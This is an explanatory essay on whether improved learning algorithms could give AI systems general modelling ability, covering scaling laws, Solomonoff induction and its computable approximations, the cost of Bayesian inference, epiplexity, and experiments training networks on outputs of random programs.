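# Could better learning algorithms give AI general modelling ability, and what would they cost to find and run?

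## What general modelling means and what present systems lack

General modelling is the ability to learn a usable probabilistic model of almost any system, including an unfamiliar one, from a modest amount of data. People have this ability to a fair degree. A mechanic can find the fault in a make of engine she has never opened, and a child can learn a playground game by watching a few rounds. AI systems in late 2026 prove famous theorems and often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. However, they learn those skills from far more data than any person ever sees, and most stop learning when their developers release them. Researchers disagree about whether machines need a new learning algorithm to model unfamiliar things as people do, or whether more computing power and steady refinement of present methods will be enough.

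### A learner and its model

Suppose a guest in a rented cottage finds a heating panel with two dials, a button and no labels. After a dozen trials of different settings, she expects the radiator to warm up within ten minutes if the left dial is above 3 and the button glows, and she has noticed no effect from the right dial. She now has a probabilistic model, a rule that assigns probabilities to what she will observe. The learning algorithm is whatever process in her head produced that rule from the trials. In machine learning, the training procedure is the learning algorithm and the trained network is the model. Claims that "AI" can or cannot learn something can easily confuse the two.

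Probability theory describes how such learning should work. Suppose the guest thinks it equally likely that the left dial sets a temperature and that it sets a timer. She turns it up, and the radiator warms within ten minutes. If that outcome has a probability of 0.9 under the temperature hypothesis and 0.3 under the timer hypothesis, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the temperature hypothesis from 50% to 75%. A second result of the same kind raises it to 90%. Two trials are enough for this only because she never gave serious weight to many other hypotheses, such as that the dial works only on Tuesdays. The weights a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data are its prior, and a good prior is a large part of why a learner can manage with little data.

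A general modeller could model a card game, a rash or the queues at a border crossing equally well. The definition needs the word "almost" because no learner does equally well on every conceivable system. Even the theoretical ideal predictor, which averages over all programs and cannot be run on any computer, favours simple explanations.

### How present systems learn

A large language model is a neural network, a long sequence of multiplications and additions that turns input text into a prediction. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers first train the network to predict the next token, a stage called pretraining. A token is a unit of text, roughly three quarters of an English word. At each position in a huge body of text, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next. The surprise of the actual next token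 is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability, so a probability of a half gives one bit and a probability of an eighth gives three. The loss is the average surprise, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

Reinforcement learning usually follows. The network produces whole attempts at a task, such as a program or a proof, a checker scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the results. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Choosing a new research direction is one such case.

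A trained model can also adapt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If a user pastes in the manual of an obscure programming language and a few sample programs, the model will often write passable code in that language, but the adaptation is lost when the session ends. So a trained model is itself a learner of sorts, and its way of learning came from pretraining rather than from a human designer. Someone who expects present methods to reach general modelling can therefore accept that pretraining uses data inefficiently and still hope that it produces a model that can learn from small amounts of data in its context.

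### The scaling formula

Developers count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. For a network with N parameters that trains on D tokens the total comes to about 6ND. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, recorded the final losses of several hundred networks of different sizes, trained on different amounts of text, and fitted a scaling law to them:

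L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because text is partly unpredictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for a finite network, and B/D^b is the penalty for finite data. The constants A and B set the size of the two penalties, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. With an exponent of 0.3, which is about what such fits give, each halving of the data penalty takes ten times as much data.

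The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget, C, between network size and data. Substituting D = C/(6N), differentiating with respect to N and setting the result to zero shows that the best split makes a times the network penalty equal to b times the data penalty. The best N then grows as C to the power b/(a+b), and the best D as C to the power a/(a+b). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives these powers as about 0.45 and 0.55, so a tenfold budget calls for a network 2.8 times as large and 3.5 times as much text. Because a and b are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out. That ratio is about 20. Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built to this recipe, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which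 took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Many later developers have deliberately used ratios well above 20, because a smaller network trained on more text is cheaper to run.

A better learning algorithm would change the constants in this formula. With an exponent of 0.3, a training method that halved B would reach the same data penalty with only a tenth of the text. Researchers often express such gains as effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, trained small networks on every combination of yearly public datasets and yearly public training recipes from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and better models and training methods were equivalent to multiplying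 it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, a run of that size in 2025 matched one with about 44 times the compute in 2019, but only the factor of 3.7 reflects something like a better learning algorithm.

The formula extrapolates poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to small runs and found that its forecasts for larger runs got worse as the gap in compute widened. Moreover, L measures prediction error on text much like the training text, so a model could have a very low loss and still be slow to work out a heating panel.

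### Three things that "the gap" can mean

When people say that AI still learns worse than humans do, they may have any of three shortfalls in mind.

One is data efficiency, the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It is measured on a learning curve by fixing the level and counting the tokens, games or examples needed to reach it. People learn language from far less data than machines do.

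Present systems also lack learning that continues after training. A new employee is better at the job after six months than after one, but a deployed language model's weights stay the same over that time, and it can keep what it picks up only as notes in its input. A test of this ability would give a system a long run of varied work and check whether it improves without losing older skills. The loss of older skills is a known hazard called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed, his former student, have founded a company, Oak Lab, around this problem. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

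The remaining shortfall is in forming reliable models of unfamiliar systems, such as the heating panel. This can be tested by giving an AI a system that its training data did not cover and counting the trials it needs before its predictions become reliable. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggests timing how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, which people do very quickly. He also suggests measuring how long an AI trained only on text from before 1700 would take to arrive at general relativity.

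These gaps could close years apart. A laboratory might find an algorithm that matches today's losses with a hundredth of the text, and still freeze the model's weights at release. A system that updated its weights every night might still need a thousand examples for each new lesson. A model with strong in-context learning might master unfamiliar devices in minutes, but only after training on the whole internet, so data efficiency in pretraining would not have improved. A prediction that machines will "learn like people" by some year therefore means little unless its author specifies a measure.

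### An early statement of the question

In 2017 the mathematician and writer Sarah Constantin believed that if strong AI arrived within a hundred years or so, it would come from a conceptual breakthrough. She was responding to people who thought that bigger and better versions of the deep learning systems of the time would soon reach human-level intelligence.

Constantin's argument starts from logic. Propositional logic, which has only "and", "or" and "not", can express that Socrates is mortal and that Plato is mortal. Expressing that all men are mortal takes predicate logic, which adds "for all" and "there exists". People constantly reason with such general statements. Probability theory extends propositional logic without much trouble, since one can assign a probability to "Socrates is mortal" and update it. But nobody knew how to assign probabilities to general statements consistently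 with the laws of probability. Part of the difficulty is that a probability needs a defined set of possible cases, and "all men" presupposes that something has already picked out the men. A 64-by-64-pixel image has no labels marking the men in it, and a definition based on those pixels may fail when a better camera produces 128-by-128 images. Constantin called a cluster of data points that resemble one another a "percept", and reserved "concept" for whatever still works after the camera changes.

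Constantin then argued that an ordinary neural network is a simplified Bayesian probability model, because replacing each of its weights with a probability distribution gives the full version. Researchers did not know how to handle general statements in the full version, so she inferred that they did not know how to in the simplified version either, though she allowed that the simplification might make the problem easier. The remaining possibility was that networks might come to represent objects internally without any human understanding how. She thought this about as likely as finding a cure for cancer by accident in a large enough heap of biological data.

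Something close to that unlikely outcome has happened. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found while working with the company's model Claude, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The hypothesis is a "for all" statement about infinitely many objects, namely that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has a real part of one half. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library certified it a day later in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in the file was the Riemann hypothesis, and several separate programs had checked the argument. Earlier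 in the autumn an OpenAI system had solved another of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours, according to Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*.

Present systems can reason with quantifiers and abstract concepts at the highest level. Constantin's argument was weakest where it inferred what networks could come to do from what researchers understood. Patel observes that deep learning has needed little new theory over the last decade and a half. But Constantin was right on the narrower point that strong AI was unlikely to come without at least minor advances. She counted convolutional networks, the standard design for recognising images, as a minor advance. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, appeared in the year she wrote, and reinforcement learning for long chains of reasoning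 came later.

Models have also improved at work outside mathematics. The evaluation organisation METR tracks their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people typically take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's original plot showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated that plot with more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities are still growing exponentially. The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow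 for uncertainty in the human times, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a measured horizon of ten hours could really be anywhere from about 4 to 23.

How much of this counts as general modelling is still in dispute. A proof checker gives a definite verdict on every attempt, using little compute and as often as needed, whereas the guest in the cottage gets one ambiguous result every ten minutes. Mathematics also comes with its objects already defined, so even a deep proof about the zeta function gives little evidence that a system can decide which objects are relevant in an unfamiliar situation. METR's own results on judgement give further grounds for doubt. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to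 design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### The two main positions

Some people think present methods will produce general modelling ability with more compute and continued refinement. Patel holds this view even though he has argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, and still describes GPT-6 as a narrow intelligence that can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot edit his videos. He expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI systems will automate the search for better methods. AI research has measures of success that a computer can check, above all the loss on text held back from training, so he thinks AI systems should become as good at it as they have become at proofs. They would then find whatever improvements are missing.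 He adds that advances in learning algorithms tend to be useful beyond the task that prompted them. For example, researchers invented the transformer to improve machine translation, and it also works well for text prediction and image generation.

Sutton and Javed hold the other view, that machines need a different kind of algorithm, one that learns continually from an agent's own experience. Sutton estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The two also call synthetic data, which developers increasingly use to extend the supply of human text, "a big mistake". They are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters, so they don't oppose scale. They object that current training stops, and that it draws on what people have written instead of what the system itself has tried.

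Patel, like Sutton and Javed, expects learning algorithms to change. He disagrees with them about who will find the new ones and whether today's systems are already good enough to help. The results of an automated search would depend heavily on its objective. Cindy Wu, whose objection Patel takes up, argues that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a system cannot game. Patel replies that held-out loss already serves this purpose. It works well for data efficiency, because a method that reaches the same loss with less text is more data-efficient by definition. But it does not reward a system for continuing to learn after release or for making sense of an unlabelled heating panel. Timing a system on new video games would reward these abilities, though each trial takes longer than a loss calculation, and a game is no longer new once it has entered the training data.

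## What theory says about the cost of a general predictor

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, published a design for an ideal general modeller in 1964. It can learn, from little data, any pattern that a computer program can generate, but no computer can run it. The open question is how closely a runnable predictor can match its performance, and how much computing that would take.

### Solomonoff induction

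Solomonoff induction treats every possible program for a universal machine as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program written as a string of bits. Each program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. The prior weight of a program of l bits is 2^-l, the chance that l fair coin tosses would spell it out. That is about one in a thousand for a 10-bit program and one in a million for a 20-bit program.

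Let M(x) be the combined weight of all programs whose output begins with the sequence x. After seeing x, the predictor assigns probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. This is Bayes' rule applied to programs. Each program predicts its own output with certainty, so a new bit either eliminates the program or leaves its weight unchanged. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

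Suppose the data so far are 01010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 16-bit program prints 01 four times and then only ones. Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-16, a ratio of 64 to 1, so the predictor gives a probability of 64/65, or about 98%, that the next bit is 0. If the next bit is 1 instead, the short program no longer fits the data and the long one gets all the weight.

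*Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) states a bound on the predictor's total error. Suppose the data come from a process μ, called the environment, which may involve chance as long as a program with access to coin tosses could simulate it. The length in bits of the shortest such program is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ). The error at each step is the sum, over all possible symbols, of the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. The expected total error over infinitely many steps is at most K(μ) ln 2, or about 0.69 times K(μ). Because this total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero.

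The proof starts from the environment's program, which has a weight of at least 2^-K(μ) in the mixture. The mixture therefore gives every sequence at least 2^-K(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so its total surprise exceeds that of a predictor that uses μ by at most K(μ) bits. By a standard inequality, the squared error is at most ln 2 times the excess surprise.

When the data involve no chance, the number of mistakes is limited by the length of the program that generates them. Each time the predictor gets a bit wrong, it eliminates programs with at least half of the remaining weight. The true program, N bits long, starts with a weight of 2^-N and is never eliminated, so the predictor can make no more than about N mistakes. Grau-Moya and colleagues give the example of an AI movie generator, whose output the predictor would eventually forecast perfectly.

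The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors come, so the predictor can still make errors after a million steps if the environment changes its rule then. It also requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses, a condition known as a "grain of truth". Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain why this is hard to satisfy when the world contains other learners that are predicting the predictor. They propose widening the set of hypotheses to include worlds with such agents.

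K(μ) also depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes it by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data, but the constant can be large. Suppose the shortest program that can run the cottage's heating panel takes up two kilobytes, or 16,000 bits. The error bound is then about 11,000, which is too large to guarantee learning from modest data. The guest needed only a dozen trials because, given what she already knew about heating, a few more bits are enough to describe the panel. Pretraining could help a network in the same way, by shortening the description of each new system.

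### Why favour short programs?

The no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert published in the 1990s, seem to rule out a general modeller. Suppose that all sequences of 20 bits are equally likely and a learner has seen the first 19. Two sequences fit, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so every learner has a 50% chance of getting the last bit right, however regular the first 19 look. In the same way, all learners do equally well on unseen cases when their results are averaged over every possible way of labelling the data.

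The usual reply is that real data look nothing like a random draw from all possible data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks have a built-in bias towards that kind of structure. Very few possible sequences have enough structure to be compressed much. There are fewer than 2^(n-c) programs shorter than n-c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c of all n-bit sequences can be compressed by more than c bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. A zip program shrinks a page of English, some 24,000 bits, by about half. The chance that it would shrink a random file of that length as much is below one in 2^11,000.

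So the theorems describe an average over data that almost nobody encounters. But this reply relies on an observation about the world, and it supports favouring simple explanations only in general terms. Two learners can both favour simple explanations but measure simplicity differently, and need very different amounts of data to model the same system. This leaves plenty of room for better learning algorithms.

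### From the ideal to something a computer can run

No general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for an hour will ever print another bit. This is Alan Turing's halting problem, and it makes M(x) uncomputable. Running more programs for longer gives estimates that approach M(x) from below, which is why Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, call it semi-computable. But nobody running the procedure can tell how far below M(x) the current estimate is.

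Grau-Moya and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fact that there are infinitely many programs, a program can run forever, and its output can be endless. Their computable version therefore includes only programs of at most L bits, stops each one after s steps, and cuts its output off at n symbols. It approaches the ideal as these limits grow.

The computing needed depends mainly on L. For an environment with a 30-bit program, the error bound is about 21, and there are about a billion 30-bit strings to try. At a million steps each, the search takes about 10^15 steps, a tiny fraction of the 6 × 10^23 operations used to train Chinchilla. For an environment with a 300-bit program, the error bound rises to only about 208, but there are about 2 × 10^90 strings to try. That search is hopeless even at one step each, although 300 bits is only about 38 characters of text. The data the ideal predictor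 needs grows in proportion to the complexity of the environment, while the computing needed for blind search grows exponentially.

Leonid Levin's 1973 search procedure is one of several attempts to get round this. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of l bits a 2^-l share of the time. If a program of that length would solve the problem in t steps, the search finishes within about 2^l × t steps, so the factor of 2^l remains. The procedure works only where a computer can recognise a solution, and it returns one program instead of an average over many.

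Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, gives a program less weight the longer it is and the longer it takes to run. This makes the mixture computable, because a program that runs forever without printing anything loses its influence. But it also makes the predictor slow to give weight to an explanation that is short but takes long to compute.

Context tree weighting, which Frans Willems and colleagues published in 1995, is fast enough for everyday use. It assumes that the next bit depends only on the last few bits, and a tree specifies how many of them matter in each situation. There are about 210 billion such trees for contexts of up to six bits. The algorithm averages over all of them exactly, but it can average a tree's branches separately and then combine them, so each new bit requires changes at only seven points. However, it can represent only short-range patterns, so it will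 never learn to predict the prime numbers, for instance.

Averaging over a vast number of hypotheses takes little computation if they share enough structure. Search time grows exponentially with program length when an algorithm treats programs as unrelated strings and tries them one at a time. Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, avoids this because each small change to the weights can lower the loss. It found values for Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters in a space too large to enumerate. But it doesn't guarantee that the resulting network is close to the best short explanation of its data.

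### Nearly ideal predictors

When a network trains on sequences from many sources, and each source ν supplies a share w(ν) of them, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is the Bayesian mixture of the sources with w as its prior. If the shares follow the 2^-length rule, this mixture is Solomonoff's predictor. The result also gives one explanation of in-context learning. A well-trained network uses the start of a sequence to narrow down which sources could have produced it, and predicts accordingly.

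Wan and Mei go further and argue that training any language model approximates Solomonoff's prior. Their proof turns the model into a family of programs that reproduce a text from its compressed form, and shows that the family's combined weight rises towards M(x) as the loss falls. But the proof doesn't limit the remaining gap, and much the same argument would work for a zip program. It also treats the trained parameters as part of the universal machine. At 16 bits each, Chinchilla's parameters come to more than a trillion bits, so the proof leaves out most of the description's length.

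Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, examine how the guarantee changes when a predictor only approximates the ideal mixture. They measure the shortfall by η, the predictor's excess loss in bits over a whole sequence, averaged over all the sources. The predictor's squared error, also averaged over the sources, exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η ln 2. For η = 0.001, that is a negligible 0.0007.

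In a single environment with prior weight w, however, the excess error can be of order η/w. With η = 0.001 and w = 2^-30, η/w is about a million, while the ideal predictor's total error in the same environment is at most 21.

Li and Teng show that the η/w term is unavoidable by building a predictor that fails in this way. They take an environment that always produces the same sequence, and find an opening stretch to which the ideal mixture gives a tiny probability, q. Their predictor copies the ideal one, except that for N steps after this opening it gives each of the two possible symbols a 50% chance. Each altered step adds at most one bit of loss, and only if the opening occurs, which has probability q under the mixture, so the average loss rises by at most qN. Setting N = η/q therefore keeps the average loss within η of the ideal. In the chosen environment, however, the opening always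 occurs. Each altered prediction is then off by a half for both symbols, which adds a half to the squared error. If q is as small as w, the total squared error is about 540,000. Li and Teng's tightest upper bound for the same numbers is about 750,000, so the construction is close to the worst case.

No system will spend a million steps guessing at an unfamiliar device, but shorter failures add even less to average loss. A predictor could be useless for all 1,000 steps of a session in an environment this rare and add only about a millionth of a bit. An unfamiliar system is by definition one with little weight in training. Held-out loss, which Patel expects automated researchers to optimise, could therefore fall very close to its minimum without showing whether a model can cope with such systems. Li and Teng suggest this explains why models combine strong benchmark averages with poor results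 in rare settings. But their predictor is built to fail, so the theorem shows only that a low average loss is compatible with such failures. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks fail in this way.

The same theory suggests giving rare families of environments more of the training data. If a family gets a share λ, the excess error on it is of order log(1/λ) + η/λ, however rare the family was before. At λ = 1% and η = 0.001 the bound is about 6, compared with 750,000 at the original weight of 2^-30. The theory also suggests mixing old data into later training, which limits forgetting. With half old data and half new, the bound is about 0.8 on both, as long as the retrained model still comes within 0.001 of the ideal for the new mixture. But developers can only add data for families of environments they have thought of. One way round this is to train on the outputs of randomly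 chosen programs, which covers a little of everything.

Another remedy is to make training penalise the square of each sequence's total loss. Rare, very large losses then count for more, and the η/w term becomes its square root. A term of a million would fall to a thousand if training came equally close to the minimum of the new objective. Li and Teng report no experiments on whether networks train well this way.

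Two further results show that the approximation can be fragile. If the exact Solomonoff predictor's universal machine differs by c bits from the one that defines the test environments, the predictor loses at most about c bits. For an approximate predictor, the bound also multiplies η by 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. Training on a limited number of sequences adds an error that shrinks exponentially with that number, but the rate in Li and Teng's proof depends on the square of the rarest sequence's probability. If that probability is 2^-30, the bound becomes informative only after roughly 10^18 sequences. Real learners may need far fewer, since the proof uses a crude inequality, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

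### The cost of exact inference

A learner that has found the right model still has to calculate with it. A Bayesian network is a standard way to write down a probabilistic model. It has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and it gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Inference means calculating the probability of one variable's values after observing other variables, such as the probability that a heating system's pump has failed when the radiator is cold.

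With 40 yes-or-no variables, the direct method adds up the probabilities of as many as 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. Depending on the network's shape, the calculation can take much less computation. If the variables form a chain, it can handle one link at a time and needs only about 160 table entries. Treewidth measures how far a network is from being this simple. It is 1 for a chain and large for a densely connected network. The standard exact algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the treewidth but only in proportion to the number of variables.

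No known exact method is fast on all networks. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag gave a reason in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), where they showed how to turn a puzzle into a network. One such puzzle is whether three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions match. In the network, each region has a variable that takes one of the three colours at random, and each border has a variable that is true when the colours on its two sides differ. "And" variables combine all the border variables into a final one. The probability that the final variable is true is the fraction of colourings that work. Deciding whether this probability is above zero is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle, and computing it exactly is as hard as counting all the solutions.

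Puzzles like this are NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The corresponding counting problems are #P-complete, and at least as hard. Gregory Cooper had already proved inference NP-hard in 1990, and others had proved some versions of it #P-complete. Kwisthout and colleagues made their construction preserve treewidth up to a constant so that they could argue for the stronger claim that no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

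3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm takes time 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's algorithm without human input, using 14 million tokens of output. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is the central operation in exact inference.

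The 2010 claim that efficient inference requires small treewidth is therefore no longer proven, and neither is Kwisthout's (2015) extension of it to finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations. Fortnow points out that the claims may still be true. Some may be provable from a different assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, re-proves several lower bounds by assuming that no algorithm can find k mutually linked points in a network in time bounded by a fixed polynomial in the network's size, even if that polynomial is multiplied by any function of k. Earlier work on constraint puzzles used the same assumption, so a weaker version of the treewidth result can probably be proved from it too.

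The NP-hardness and #P-hardness results still stand because they never depended on the refuted hypothesis. They rule out fast exact inference on all networks unless P equals NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026. A recent theorem about the permanent supports them without any unproven assumption. The permanent of an n-by-n table is found by taking every way to pick one entry from each row and column, multiplying the entries picked, and adding up the products. A Bayesian network can encode it with coin tosses that select entries, variables that check that the selection is valid, and variables that are true with probabilities equal to the selected entries. Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, describes Anthropic's proof that computing the permanent by additions and multiplications alone takes more steps than any polynomial in n. Exact inference methods that use only those two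 operations must therefore be slow on some networks, even if P equals NP. However, the proven minimum number of steps grows only slightly faster than a polynomial.

The refutation has no practical effect for now. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers engineers already use.

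A learning algorithm that can model almost any system won't do exact inference in every network, so it has to approximate or favour models whose structure keeps inference tractable. Approximation doesn't always help, since even an approximately most probable explanation is hard to find in general. But all these results concern the worst case. Real systems, such as a heating panel, aren't built to encode hard computational problems, and the theorems don't show how often inference about them is that hard anyway.

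### What a learner with limited compute can extract

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it is a poor measure of what a real learner can get from data. For example, a good pseudorandom generator can stretch a 128-bit seed into a billion bits. Their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny because a short program produces them all, but a learner without the seed would need an astronomical amount of computing to distinguish them from coin tosses.

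Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the learner's limits into account. It considers only programs that can run within a given time budget, and uses each one as a probabilistic model of the data. The best program is the one that minimises the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to encode the data using it. That program's length is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with that budget can extract. The number of bits needed to encode the data is the time-bounded entropy, the part that is noise to that learner. The pseudorandom bits have almost no epiplexity and a billion bits of entropy. Repetitive computer code has little of either. Photographs of animals have a lot of epiplexity, but shuffling their pixels destroys it.

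The area between a network's loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate of how much structure the network has learned. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens and then stays level, the area is half a billion bits, or about 60 megabytes. Finzi and colleagues also give a more rigorous method, which compares a teacher network with a student.

The measure resolves some puzzles in information theory. In the classical theory, a fixed calculation can't add information, yet AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from only the rules and its own games. The rules already determine the best move, so an observer with unlimited computing power wouldn't need AlphaZero's large network, but a limited observer has to learn the strategies that follow from the rules. Another puzzle is that language models learn English better when they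 read it from left to right, although in the classical theory a text holds the same information in either direction.

Epiplexity also bears on data efficiency, because how much a learner can learn from a dataset depends on its compute. Finzi and colleagues found that epiplexity correlates with how well models do on data unlike their training data. They use it to explain why training on text transfers more broadly than training on images. They caution that it doesn't guarantee transfer to any particular task, since it measures how much structure a model has absorbed, not whether that structure is relevant. Researchers have since begun to build epiplexity into training. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) analyses an approximation to it that gradient descent can optimise directly.

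Conway's Game of Life shows how a simple program can produce rich training data. A few rules determine which squares of a grid are filled at the next step. With unlimited computing, an observer could predict every grid by applying the rules. A learner without enough computing to simulate every step does better to learn the moving shapes that emerge, such as gliders, and what happens when they collide. Its model ends up longer than the program that generated the data, and parts of the model may be useful elsewhere.

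## Experiments that train networks on computer programs instead of human data

Blind search through programs takes time that grows exponentially with program length. Researchers can avoid this by running large numbers of random programs and training a neural network to predict their outputs. Several groups have tried this since 2024, and by late 2026 some of their networks could partly predict text, images and sound without having trained on any. These experiments test how much general modelling ability computing power can supply without data about the world.

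### Amortised inference

Suppose half of a network's training sequences come from a coin that always lands heads, and half from a fair coin. Of the sequences that begin with three heads, eight in nine come from the first coin, so the next toss is heads in 17 cases out of 18. A network that minimises its loss will learn to give heads a probability of 17/18 after three heads. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but nobody programmed the network to apply it, and the network only learned how such sequences tend to continue. Researchers call this amortised inference, because most of the computation needed for inference is done once, during training, and spread over every later use.

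The method suits Solomonoff's prior because running a program is far easier than inferring the program from its output. A computer can run a random 300-bit program for a thousand steps in a fraction of a second, but a blind search for programs that produce a given output would be hopeless. A network trained on enough outputs might learn to recognise the common kinds of program that produce them without searching.

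### Random programs as training data

Grau-Moya and colleagues were the first to train networks in this way on the outputs of a universal machine. They compared transformers with four kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. One of these, the LSTM, was the standard design for text before transformers. They built each kind in three sizes and trained every network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols.

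Some of the networks trained on sequences generated by random trees of the kind that context tree weighting averages over. That algorithm predicts such data optimally, so the networks could be compared with the best possible predictor. The largest transformer matched it, and on an example sequence their predictions overlapped almost completely. The largest LSTM came close. Gradient descent can therefore find something equivalent to Bayesian averaging over a huge number of hypotheses, at least when the hypotheses are simple.

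Other networks were trained on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and the largest transformer did best by a clear margin. A last group was trained on random programs in a language with seven instructions. No computer can run the optimal predictor for these programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues used the programs' lengths to calculate an upper bound on its loss. The networks had a lower loss than this bound without being given the programs, but the bound is loose.

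Training on random programs made transformers only slightly more accurate on the 15 algorithmic tasks. Transformers also failed on both the tree-based data and the algorithmic tasks when the test sequences were 1,024 symbols long instead of 256. They had learned to imitate Bayesian averaging on sequences of the length they were trained on, but had not learned a procedure that also works on longer ones.

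Grau-Moya and colleagues also proved that a predictor is still universal when the designer makes some programs much more likely than others, as long as every program keeps some chance of selection. Later work relies on this theorem. In their programming language, a better way of sampling programs raised the yield of interesting ones by a factor of 137.

### Random networks as training data

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, generated data with small LSTMs whose weights were random. A string of random characters contains nothing to learn, but passing it through such a network produces patterns, such as recurring characters and sequences. Passing the output through further random networks adds more structure. Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million 512-character sequences of this data, then tested them on English Wikipedia, a German book and program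 code without training them on any of these.

Bloem compared the transformers with a Markov model, which counts how often each character follows the few before it in the same 512 characters. The transformers did substantially better on the real data, and larger ones did better still, but they failed to beat the Markov model on most of the artificial test data. One artificial test repeats a simple pattern in which six random bits are followed by the same six in reverse order. The transformers did not solve this task, even though half of the bits are fully predictable.

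The failure resembles the one that Li and Teng proved possible, since random LSTMs presumably produce mirrored bits very rarely.

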